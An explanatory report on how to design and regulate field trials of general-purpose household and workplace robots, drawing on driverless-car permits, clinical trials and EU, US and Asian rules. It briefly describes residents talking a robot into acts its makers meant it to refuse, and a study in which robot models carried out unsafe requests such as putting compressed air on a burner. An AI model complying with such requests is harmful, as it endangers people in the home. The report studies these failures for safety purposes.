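# Designing field trials for general-purpose household and workplace robots

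## What these robots are and what a field trial must find out

A general-purpose robot is meant to carry out many different tasks on request, in places that are new to it. One machine might load the dishwasher, fold shirts and bring an elderly resident a glass of water. Most robots at work today are an older type that repeats one job, such as spray-painting cars. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts their number at around 5 million. General-purpose robots run on foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, including controlling a robot's body.

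A field trial tests such a robot where people will use it, with those people present. Companies have begun to put general-purpose robots into homes and workplaces, and no law yet specifies the order of tests there, who should take part, or when a test must stop. For now, the companies largely decide how to design their trials.

### From a spoken request to a movement

Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet. They then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks, many made by people steering a robot by hand, and sometimes on practice in simulation. The result is a robot policy, the learned program that turns camera images, other sensor data and instructions into movements.

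Suppose a resident asks for a cup to go in the dishwasher. Software turns the speech into text. A neural network converts the words, the latest camera images and the robot's joint angles into long lists of numbers and processes them together, which links the word "cup" with one patch of the picture. It outputs a short series of target positions for the arms and grippers, often covering a second or less. A conventional motor controller, which involves no learning, calculates the electric current each motor needs to reach those targets and corrects it many times a second. The cycle then repeats with new images. For longer chores, some developers use two models, a slower one that breaks the request into steps and a faster one that produces the movements.

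Robots differ in where their computing happens. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these models are too large to run on the robot itself, so the robot depends on a distant server and the connection to it. 1X's home robot, NEO, carries its own computer for safety-critical functions, perception and decisions, according to the company's *NEO Factory* (2026).

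An engineer who programs a conventional factory arm specifies its path, so she can list every position the arm will pass through, compute its speed at each, and fence off that space. Nobody can write such a list for a robot policy, because the movement depends on the whole camera image and the wording of the request, and a small change in either may change what the arm does. Training shapes how the policy responds to situations that resemble the training data, but engineers learn how it responds to other situations only by testing it. Homes produce unfamiliar situations all day. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) mentions moving chairs, toys on the floor, wandering pets and a cup that turns up in a different room each day.

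Sinha and colleagues explain that roboticists have traditionally defined safety as staying out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as those in which the robot's arm overlaps a person. With such a definition, a designer can often prove that the controller keeps the robot out of those states. But no one has a workable way to specify the states in which an object is dangerous because of what it is, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense rules one by one.

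Engineers can still limit the robot's physical motion, since a motor's maximum torque and a base's top speed hold regardless of what the policy outputs. But they have no comparable limit on which objects the robot will put on top of others.

### Contact, context and misuse

The most familiar danger is physical contact, which can mean a blow, a crushed finger or a fall. For example, a child might put a hand on the robot's elbow as the arm folds and get a finger caught in the joint. *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, a statement by the American warehouse-humanoid maker Agility Robotics, adds an easily overlooked case, in which a robot that is switched off pinches someone who is moving it. The company also admits that its robots still fall over. It accepts this inside a closed work cell, where barriers separate the robot from workers, but calls it intolerable in a home.

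A contextual hazard depends on what things are and how they relate, not just on force or speed. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater while tidying a sofa. The arm moves slowly, touches nobody and finishes the task. They call this a failure of "semantic safety" and use "contextual hazard" for a wider class that also includes collisions and falls. They also observe that the harm in such cases tends to come long after the mistake. A trial that records only collisions and emergency stops would therefore count the blanket incident as a success.

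Misuse and intrusion require a person with bad or careless intentions. Someone in the household may talk the robot into an act its makers meant it to refuse, or an outsider may gain access to its cameras, microphones or controls. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2020 incident in which a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, recorded a woman on the toilet. A general-purpose robot has better cameras than a vacuum cleaner, which sees the home from floor level, and it also has hands and can open doors. Intrusion is the danger a trial is least likely to detect, because the victim may never learn of it.

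### What is in use in late 2026

The largest announced home test is in China. GigaAI, a start-up in Wuhan, unveiled its SeeLight S1, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, on 20 May 2026. *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (Chen and Liu, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot makes a bed, cooks eggs with tomatoes, cleans a toilet, hangs out laundry and feeds the fish. In *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), Zhu Zheng, the company's chief scientist, says the S1 follows no pre-written script and perceives, understands and acts in a continuous loop.

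The same article reports that serving a breakfast of bread and reheated chicken in a model apartment took just under eight minutes, after less than a month of training on the site. It also cites users' reports of household robots taking more than five minutes to tidy four books, taking over ten minutes to fold one garment, and spilling water from mugs.

The number of S1s in ordinary homes is harder to establish. Shen and Du wrote on 7 June that the first 100 had entered household testing; two days later Chen and Liu wrote that the company planned to send 100 to ordinary households, free, from the third quarter. Geekspin's *China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes* describes a first phase of 100 robots in the homes of employees and other technology workers, followed by a wider free trial, which could reconcile the two reports. In late August, a promotional text on the Chinese news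 portal 中华网, *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), described the S1 as working in a real residential community in Wuhan but did not give the number of flats.

GigaAI means to select households with diverse family structures, and Zhu expects them to include homes with children and elderly residents. A company vice-president told Chen and Liu that GigaAI would collect what the robot records during tasks, with users' informed consent, and use it only to check functions, find faults and improve the product. Neither newspaper report mentions a condition that would end the trial.

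1X has so far taken orders for more robots than it has delivered. It opened orders for NEO, a two-legged humanoid, in October 2025, and reports that within five days buyers reserved 10,000, its whole planned output for a year. The trade journalist Oitzman gives the price as $20,000, with a $200 deposit, or $499 a month. For chores NEO has not learned, a person elsewhere can watch and steer it remotely. In April 2026 the company wrote that the robots then leaving its factory were going first to its own staff, partly for testing in their homes, and that some customers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming". At the end of that month, *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) listed 1X among the American makers still ramping up.

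Far more humanoid robots have been shipped than are doing real work in workplaces. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues behind most of the recent growth. *China can build humanoids at scale* (Chan, 2026) cites the view of Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, that most humanoids remain "performative rather than functional". According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), one robot maker's founder put the number really working in the low thousands.

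Agility, which has perhaps the longest commercial record in the field, earned $174,362 in revenue in the first half of 2026. It had nine committed customer sites, three robots at the logistics company GXO, and three at the parts maker Schaeffler by Schaeffler's count (eight by Agility's). Its machines have logged more than 65,000 operating hours, but this experience transfers poorly to homes. Agility says it is still working towards a robot that can safely leave the work cell, so those hours provide little evidence about how a robot would perform with people within reach.

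### What 99% leaves over

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes a day, which any trial has to take into account. If a chore takes 50 movements and errors are independent, the robot's chance of completing it without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%.

Most of those mistakes are harmless, such as a dropped sock or a second try at a door handle. Safety depends on the share that injure someone, and a laboratory score is little help in estimating it. If 100 robots each made 100 mistakes a day for 30 days, they would make 300,000 mistakes. If one in 100,000 injured a person, the trial would see about three injuries. If the robots improved to a 99.99% success rate, each would make one mistake a day. The same proportion would then give an expected 0.03 injuries, but the proportion might not stay the same.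 The remaining mistakes may well cluster in unusual situations, such as when a toddler is underfoot or a pan has been left on the stove, and those mistakes could be more harmful. Robots running copies of the same policy also share its blind spots, so their errors will not be independent.

Agility rejects 95% reliability as a standard for the home and defines safety as a calculated risk of injury that outside parties have checked. This argument suits Agility's commercial interests, since its customers are warehouses, but it is also right. A field trial should therefore measure the risk of injury.

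The main question is how often the robot hurts people, so a trial needs to count injuries and divide them by exposure. The usual unit of exposure will be the robot-hour, one hour in which one robot is active among people. An injury count is hard to interpret without robot-hours, and public figures about humanoids often lack any such denominator. For example, GXO reports that Agility's robots have moved more than 100,000 crates at one warehouse, but Nexithon Technologies notes that neither company has said how many robots moved them or how many hours it took.

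A trial must also find out which tasks were under way, which rooms they were in, and who was present when injuries and near misses happened. An average over all homes can hide the fact that a robot is safe with two adults but dangerous with a crawling child. The trial must also find out whether the safeguards work. A month without injuries may mean that the robot stopped in time whenever someone stepped in front of it, or that nobody stepped in front of it.

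### Trial, pilot, beta programme, launch

In this report, a trial is a test whose result could be negative. Its designers write down beforehand what would count as failure, and they set stopping rules, which are the conditions for halting a robot, a stage or the whole trial. Companies use the word more loosely, as in "free trial", which means only that the customer doesn't have to pay yet.

Companies run a pilot to find out whether a product is useful enough to buy. Toyota's Canadian plants took on Agility's robots after a pilot, but a pilot can succeed in this sense and leave the injury rate unknown. In a beta programme, people use an unfinished product and report its faults, which the maker fixes as it goes. There are always more faults to find, so no result counts as failure. In a launch, the maker sells a product it has already decided is ready, and anything it learns afterwards comes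 from customers.

Judging by GigaAI's stated purposes, its Wuhan programme is closer to a beta programme than to a trial, as is 1X's testing in its employees' homes. Taking orders for NEO is a product launch, although those orders have yet to be delivered. None of this shows that either robot is unsafe, but a first year without reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety unless the companies also published hours of use, injuries and the rules for when they would have stopped.

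### Three models to borrow from, and one invented trial

Driverless-car permits, the best known of which are California's, let a company onto public roads in stages, each with its own permission and reporting duties. Unlike a car, which does one task in public under traffic law, a home robot does hundreds of tasks in private.

Clinical trials test a new drug in phases, first on a few people and then on more. They follow a plan written in advance, and often an independent board can recommend stopping the trial. Robot trials differ because a robot's software may change every week, while a drug stays the same throughout its trial. A robot's arm can also hit a visitor who hasn't agreed to take part, whereas a drug acts mainly on the patient who consented to take it.

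Standards for collaborative robots, the industrial arms that share a workspace with people, limit how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body. These standards were written for adult workers and known tasks, and limiting force does not prevent other hazards, such as a robot leaving a blanket on a heater.

One invented example is a trial of a wheeled, two-armed home robot. It has three 30-day stages, each with its own limits and conditions for moving on.

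| Stage (illustration) | Homes | Active hours per day | Robot-hours in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 100 | 4 | 12,000 |

Robot-hours are the number of homes times hours per day times days, with one robot per home. The total is 14,700. Stage 3 accounts for over four-fifths of this and uses as many robots as GigaAI's first batch. Stage 1 accounts for 2%, which is enough to expose gross faults while putting only five households at risk, but far too little to measure how often a rare injury occurs.

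## Who gives permission: driverless-car permits and the rules for robots

The decision to send robots to the illustrative trial's first five homes rests mostly with the manufacturer and the residents who let the robots in. A driverless car in California, by contrast, would need approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before the first stage and again before each later one.

California's current driverless-car rules date from 28 April 2026. They are an unusually detailed example of how a government can allow a machine into public places in stages, and anyone drafting a permit for robots would probably start from them.

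### Three permits, each earned on the road

California has let companies test autonomous vehicles with a driver at the wheel since 2014 and without one since 2018. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the new rules require a company to progress from one permit to the next, based partly on its test mileage. The earlier rules did not require this progression.

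California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a company to test its cars in controlled conditions before testing them on public roads. The controlled conditions must imitate each "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the company intends the car to drive itself. The close equivalent in a home trial is the operating scope, the written list of tasks, rooms, objects, people and conditions in which the robot may act. The car company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and list every test car with its software version.

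Under the first permit, the company puts a trained driver at the wheel, ready to take over at once. The driver must have held a licence for three years and have an almost clean record. The company may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

After 50,000 miles of autonomous driving across the whole domain, the company can apply to remove the driver. It reports its mileage and the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures. It tells local authorities which roads it will use, when, and with how many cars, and it gives police and firefighters a plan for handling an empty car. Its remote staff must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds.

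Before it can deploy commercially, the company must drive another 50,000 miles, this time with the driver's seat empty. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, it must then satisfy the department that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the rules never define that phrase, so the department has considerable discretion.

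| Permit | Who supervises | Autonomous miles needed first (light vehicles) | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | A trained driver in the seat | None on public roads | Test without charging passengers |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | 50,000 with a driver | Test without charging passengers |
| Deployment | Remote staff | A further 50,000 without a driver | Operate commercially (robotaxis also need a separate state approval) |

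Heavy trucks need ten times these distances, and vehicles that stay below 25 miles an hour need 10,000 miles at each step.

A car averaging 20 miles an hour in city traffic covers 50,000 miles in 2,500 hours, close to the 2,400 robot-hours in stage 2 of the illustrative trial. That is enough driving to expose frequent faults and give the DMV a record to examine, but not enough to show that the car is as safe as a human driver. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a car as dangerous as the average driver would be expected to cause only 0.0006 deaths over 50,000 miles.

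### The safety case, and the changes that reopen it

A company must now submit a safety case for every permit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Covington contrasts this requirement with the federal system, in which the road-safety regulator has invited voluntary self-assessments for nearly a decade but does not approve or comment on them, and mostly receives high-level descriptions of the product.

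The DMV lists 14 areas that a safety case must cover. The company must describe how it will use the car among the public, the operational design domain, the design of the system, and how it fitted the self-driving equipment to the vehicle. It must also describe its testing, the controls and displays that people rely on, safety management, maintenance, and remote operations. The other five areas are incident response, what happens after a crash, dealings with police and firefighters, cybersecurity, and misuse. If a company thinks an area does not apply, it must justify leaving it out, and the DMV can ask outside experts to read the safety case.

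Four of the areas (the domain, remote operations, emergency services and misuse) apply only once the driver leaves the car. A home trial would have to address misuse from the start, because a child can tell the robot to pick up the cat during its first hour in the house, even with an engineer standing beside it.

A driverless permit covers only what the company described. The company must apply to the DMV again to change the level of automation, use a new type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, enter a new area, change the days or hours of operation, relax a restriction such as one on bad weather, or add a different make or model. For a light vehicle, the new application requires another 25,000 miles with a driver and a new description of the safety case.

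Software updates are not on the list. As long as an update changes none of those seven things, the company can replace the driving software and decide whether it has tested the new version enough. Developers revise this software constantly, and a department that approved every version would bring testing to a halt. But a software update can change what a home robot does near a hot stove while its speed, rooms and hours stay the same, so regulators who copied California's list for home robots would leave out the change most likely to matter.

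The list also fits the illustrative trial badly. Going from two active hours a day to four would count as a change of hours. But expanding from 20 homes to 100 in the same area with the same model would not be among the seven changes, even though it would expose five times as many households to any fault the robots share.

### Remote staff, monthly reports and partial restrictions

The DMV separates two jobs that home-robot companies tend to combine. A remote driver steers and brakes the car in real time, while a remote assistant gives it information or a new goal but does not drive. The remote driver needs a DMV permit and a record as clean as a test driver's, and the company must explain how it will prevent fatigue. The assistant needs an ordinary driving licence. Both need training for each type of task they handle, and both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop. DMV officials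 told the Assembly's committee that a foreign licence counts, so a company can put these staff abroad. None of these rules apply to people who remotely steer robots in Californian homes.

Companies with test permits now report every month on miles driven, system failures that made a test driver take over, driverless cars that got stuck in a traffic lane, and hard braking, which the rules define by a specific rate of deceleration. Crash reports follow a federal timetable. Companies must file even when they have nothing to report, so the DMV can tell a month without incidents from a missing form. Before these rules, the DMV knew about stuck cars only from social media and the news.

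For a designer of robot trials, the most useful change is the DMV's new power to impose partial restrictions. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When the robotaxi company Cruise (which later lost its permit) had a run of incidents in August 2023 that included blocking emergency crews, the department had to persuade it to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars, keep to a smaller area, operate for fewer hours or put a person back in the vehicle. California DMV's announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also lists limits on speed and weather. A company gets a restriction lifted by showing that it has fixed the problem.

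The DMV can still revoke a permit. The grounds include driving outside the approved domain, ignoring a request for information, and posing an unreasonable risk. The DMV normally gives the holder of a testing permit 15 days' notice, but gives none if it finds an imminent hazard.

According to the Assembly's briefing, the DMV had acted against only two companies since it began authorising tests. The other was Pony.ai, whose car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021 after rounding errors shut down its driving system. With so few cases, nobody can be sure why the department did not act more often, but an official who can only end a programme will probably wait for something serious. In the illustrative trial, a regulator with partial powers could respond to a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, by halving the robot's hours, banning cooking or sending an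 engineer back into each home.

The rules may not last in their current form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to challenge them in court and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to undo them.

### What a robot maker must do before the first home

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a home robot's behaviour before a company delivers the robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards, but it has none for general-purpose home robots. Most of its powers apply after a product is on sale. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, must tell the Commission within 24 hours, and a recall may follow. A company that has not looked for defects, and whose robot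 has not yet hurt anyone, may have nothing to report.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Inspectors can enforce this before an accident happens, but neither the employer nor the robot's maker needs approval to begin a trial. Employers must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Federal rules exempt people who privately employ someone to clean, cook or look after children in their own home, so a nanny working next to a trial robot might have less protection than a warehouse worker next to the same machine.

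The American measures of 2026 mostly concern robots' country of origin and their effect on jobs. *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reports that in July the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids, which generally need this authorisation to be sold in the country. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to bar the military from using Chinese robots. Neither measure sets conditions for testing robots in homes.

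San Mateo County in California has gone further. Its supervisors voted unanimously in August to regulate commercial humanoids, with requirements including permits and an emergency kill switch, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). In September they voted 4–0 to set up a permit system for businesses that use autonomous robots. The scheme is also meant to make firms that replace workers offer them equal-pay jobs, severance or retraining fees, according to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026). Because the county is licensing businesses that use robots, a manufacturer that lends one to a family is in a different position.

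In *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a monthly review from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, Emmet Cole writes that regulators are "playing catch-up" and that safety standards for humanoids at home and in industry are still being developed. He also describes a plan to test a humanoid in the Everest region, which had to wait while officials drafted guidelines because Nepal had no legal framework for non-human climbers. In an American home, the same gap in the law lets a test go ahead.

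The European Union requires more before a robot can be sold. Its Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that changes to the AI Act's timetable do not postpone that date. A manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the regulation's health and safety requirements, compile technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity before putting the CE mark on a machine. It can do this alone for most machinery, but it needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body, when a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function.

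A robot whose learned policy controls when it stops for a child might well need that assessor, although a company could argue that its network does not evolve because training ends before delivery. If conventional circuits control stopping and the policy is used only for tidying up, the robot probably would not need one, and no outsider would have to consider whether it might leave a blanket on a heater.

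A company cannot avoid these duties by lending out its robots for free. EU product law covers any machine that a business supplies for use, whether or not anyone pays, and exempts research machines only for temporary use in laboratories.

### Article 60 and household robots

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating trials themselves. It exempts testing before a product goes on sale, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". Article 60 sets out how companies may test certain high-risk systems in those conditions.

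The company writes a testing plan and submits it to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law does not allow tacit approval. The company registers the test and appoints qualified people to oversee it. Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.

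Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, because a manager can ignore the ranking, but a robot can cause injuries, such as scalds, that nobody can reverse.

As adopted in 2024, Article 60 applies to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Tidying a home is not on the list, so the article does not cover an ordinary household robot. A household robot could still count as high-risk because it is machinery, but the 2024 text leaves the testing of such products to other laws. A workplace robot might be covered if it also assigned tasks to staff or monitored their performance.

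In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending Article 60 to a group of regulated products that included machinery. How Article 60 applies to household robots after the 2026 amendments therefore depends on whether the final wording keeps this extension and still includes machinery in it. A company planning a European trial would be wise to get the national authority's view in writing.

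### Zones and sandboxes in East Asia

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority lets a company try something that existing rules forbid or do not cover, for a limited time and on agreed conditions. Japan set up a special zone for robot testing in Fukuoka in 2003 and a national sandbox in 2018. Since April 2023 it has had a simpler system for small delivery robots, whose operators must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before using the pavements.

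South Korea started its sandbox in 2019. Companies can get an exemption for up to two years and renew it once. In 2020 the government designated a zone in Daegu for testing robot arms that work while their base is moving, which the safety rules did not then allow for. In November 2023 the country opened its pavements to mobile robots that have passed safety certification, and their operators must carry insurance. Both countries gave a few companies temporary exemptions before adopting permanent rules for all.

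In China, a 2022 regulation in Shenzhen lets companies try out low-risk AI products for which no national standard exists. The national government's newest proposal, a draft mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that the industry ministry published on 2 December 2026, deals with how a finished robot treats its user. It would require a robot to identify itself as a machine, get explicit consent before intimate contact, and have a one-click switch for its emotional mode, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026). The draft is not in force, and it would not settle whether a company such as GigaAI may start a trial in a hundred homes.

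### Four ways to arrange permission

The existing schemes suggest four ways to authorise a home trial. In the first, a company cannot begin until an authority grants it a permit. In the second, it only has to notify the authority of its plan and starting date. In the third, it certifies its own readiness and gives its safety data to a monitoring board that is independent of the manufacturer and can recommend a halt. The fourth is a sandbox, with a fixed end date and a limited number of places.

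| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | A first home visit by a company with no credible safety case; expansion before anyone outside has seen the earlier results | Officials able to judge a safety case; months of waiting; insurance and paperwork |
| Notification | Trials that no authority knows about; slow warnings to other households after an accident | Very little, for the company or the state |
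| Self-certification with a monitoring board | A company carrying on because it has explained away its own bad data | Fees for the board; access to raw data; some loss of control for the company |
| Time-limited sandbox | Exposure of many homes at once; a "temporary" test that never ends | Close attention from officials to every participant, so few companies get in |

If companies had to notify an authority of each trial, the authority would at least know how many robots were in ordinary homes, which is still unclear for GigaAI's robots in Wuhan. It would also know whom to call if another company using the same model reported a fire. But it could not stop a badly prepared company from starting a trial.

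A monitoring board can respond faster than a government office and can look at data that a company would never publish. But the company usually chooses and pays the members, and it may be free to ignore their recommendations. Careless companies are also the least likely to appoint a board, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer makes them. A university would normally need its ethics committee's approval before testing a robot on people, whereas a company spending its own money usually has no such duty.

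Sandboxes are useful when officials do not yet know what to require, because they let officials learn alongside the companies. They are poorly suited to handling a hundred applicants. They also work best when there is a rule to suspend, because the company accepts conditions in return for the exemption. A company has little reason to apply where no rule stops it from putting robots in homes, as in the United States.

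### Should a home trial need a permit?

The argument for a permit is that existing law acts only after a defect or an injury, through recalls, lawsuits and accident reports, while a trial deliberately puts people near a machine whose defects nobody has found yet. A householder can weigh the risk and accept it, but a visiting child or a next-door neighbour endangered by a fire gets no such choice. The company wants to reach the next stage, so a permit gives the decision to someone who gains nothing from approving the trial. It can also require every company to report the same events per robot-hour, which would let outsiders compare trials.

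Opponents reply that home robots are less dangerous than cars. A car weighing 1,800 kilograms and travelling at 40 miles an hour carries about 290,000 joules of kinetic energy. A 60-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second carries 30 joules, about a ten-thousandth as much. This is a good argument about collisions, and it supports a lighter regime than California's. It does not cover contextual hazards such as house fires, whose energy does not come from the robot's motors. It also leaves out failures that affect many machines at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to the California State Assembly's figures. Home robots running the same policy could also all fail on the same day.

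A robot permit would apply even in private homes, because it would regulate the company's act of testing an unproven product on people. This answers a second objection, that California can attach conditions to the use of its public roads, but homeowners may bring whatever they like into their living rooms. Governments already regulate gas fitting and electrical wiring in private homes, and a company testing a new drug needs authorisation even if the patient takes it at home.

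Enforcement is the harder part of this objection. A California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours. Police don't patrol inside homes, and an inspector would generally need the resident's consent or a warrant to enter. Regulators enforcing a robot permit would have to rely on the robot's logs and participants' complaints, and they would catch fewer violations.

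Another objection to permits is delay. The Robot Report's *California lawmakers open the gate for autonomous trucks in the state* (2026) recounts that self-driving trucks were already gaining ground in other states while California kept them off its roads until April 2026. Carrier Atlas, a trucking publication, adds that many Californian companies had to test their heaviest vehicles in states such as Texas. But a ban held those companies up, and the permit ended it, so this is better evidence against having no route to permission than against permits. Still, the DMV took 20 months to get from its first draft to the final rules. It gives itself ten business days to tell an applicant for a testing permit whether the application is complete, but sets no deadline for a decision. Each month of waiting also keeps robots from people who might benefit, such as someone who cannot get a glass of water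 without help. A robot permit could borrow Article 60's 30-day limit, after which silence counts as approval, but this is safe only if the authority has enough staff to review applications in time.

The last common objection is that permits favour large firms. The number of companies licensed to test with a driver in California has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36. The 2026 rules cannot have caused that fall, because the Assembly's briefing gave the figures less than six weeks after the DMV adopted the rules, and companies leave a young industry for many reasons. Still, the cost of $5 million in cover and a 14-part safety case would be a much heavier burden for a start-up than it is for Waymo, Google's sister company. The application fee is trivial by comparison, at $3,600 for up to ten cars.

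Regulators can reduce this burden by scaling it to the exposure, as California does when it requires 10,000 miles for slow vehicles instead of 50,000. In the illustrative trial, the company might only have to notify the regulator before entering the first five homes, and get a full permit before expanding to the hundred. But the first five households would then receive the robot when people know least about it and no official has checked the company's preparations. If the law requires little at that stage, a monitoring board has to be in place before the first delivery.

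## Defining the scope and the evidence needed before the first home

A monitoring board cannot judge whether a robot is ready for five homes until the company has written down the robot's operating scope. The scope of a general-purpose robot is hard to define because residents can ask it for anything. The practical solution is to list what the robot may do and forbid everything else, since a company that listed only forbidden things might ban knives but forget broken glass.

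| Part of the scope (illustration) | Stage 1 rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Pick up toys and clothes; fold laundry; load plastic dishes into the dishwasher; clear and tidy tables |
| Objects | Only objects under 1 kg that the robot recognises; never knives, hot liquids, medicines or cleaning chemicals, even if a resident insists |
| Rooms | Living room, hall, and kitchen with the stove switched off at the wall |
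| People | Adults who have agreed to take part; if a child, visitor or pet comes in, the robot puts down its load and waits |
| Conditions | Lights on, floor dry, network connection working |
| Any other request | The robot declines, tells the resident what it can do instead, and logs the request |

The scope needs a safe state for each task, meaning a condition the robot can hold without adding danger, because declining a task is not always enough. If a resident calls the robot away while it is carrying a full bowl, the safe state is probably the bowl on a table and the arms folded, since switching off the motors might drop the bowl. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safe non-completion" for a task that fails without harming anyone or anything.

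They also propose giving the robot its safety requirements and its tasks through separate inputs. A guest could then ask the robot to fetch something from a room that is off limits to it, but the request would not give it permission to enter. In the illustrative trial, residents could narrow the scope, for example by closing off a study, but nobody in the home could widen it.

The company cannot leave enforcement to the model's judgement. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, gave six recent models four unsafe requests, 20 times each, on a real two-armed robot. Four of the models refused in most trials when asked to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The other requests were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster, and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. No model refused any of these more than once in 20 trials.

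Something outside the model therefore has to check its actions against the scope. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a check from a second, faster model that looks at the camera images. This second model approves or rejects the request and then each proposed movement. During a long movement, it also approves or rejects any opening of the gripper or pouring. A cord that tightened halfway through a movement would not trigger that last check.

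### Why a home is harder to delimit than a road network

A household robot's scope depends on facts that cameras may not show. Tsai and colleagues point out that a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one. A rule against hot liquids therefore requires a robot that can measure temperature. A driverless-car company, by contrast, can draw its operating area on a map, and the car can check its position and speed with instruments.

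Some of these facts concern past events. If the robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and then folds it, the cloth may look clean when the next request comes. Tsai and colleagues argue that the robot should keep treating the cloth as dirty until it has evidence that the same cloth is clean, and that a record marked "cleaned" is not enough. Robots are also unreliable judges of their own progress. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that this Google DeepMind model, which plans tasks for robots, sorted video frames into five levels of task completion with 57.4% accuracy, better than the competing models they tested.

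People also have expectations that they don't state when they make a request. Sinha and colleagues note that someone who asks a robot to "clean the kitchen" expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia. The illustrative scope deals with this crudely by banning all cleaning chemicals, which makes the robot less useful and means that stage 1 will provide no evidence of how it handles bleach.

### A lamp, a cord and a glass pitcher

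Even tidying a table can be hazardous. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can follow a collision-free path and still drag the pitcher onto the floor.

A hazard analysis starts from the harm, here a falling pitcher, and works back to its possible causes. For each cause, the company names a safeguard, a test, and the remaining risk. This example adapts several safeguards and tests from Tsai and colleagues.

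| Cause | Safeguard | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot misses the cord around the handle | It looks from a second angle, then asks the resident if it still cannot tell | Keep the request, lamp and pitcher the same; change only the cord's route | A thin cord; a resident who answers without looking |
| It sees the cord but misjudges the pull | It lifts slowly and stops if the force on the arm rises | Use full and empty pitchers | A light pitcher tips before the sensor registers the pull |
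| Another task interrupts, and the robot loses track of the cord | It checks again before resuming | Interrupt the task, move the cord, repeat the request | Someone moves the pitcher after the check |
| It stops with the cord tight | It slackens the cord before holding still | Trigger stops at several points in the lift | A power cut in mid-lift |

The company also has to rate how bad the outcome could be. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, separates death and severe injury from a lower level that includes minor injuries and material damage. A broken pitcher normally belongs in the lower level, but it could belong in the higher one if a toddler might crawl through the glass.

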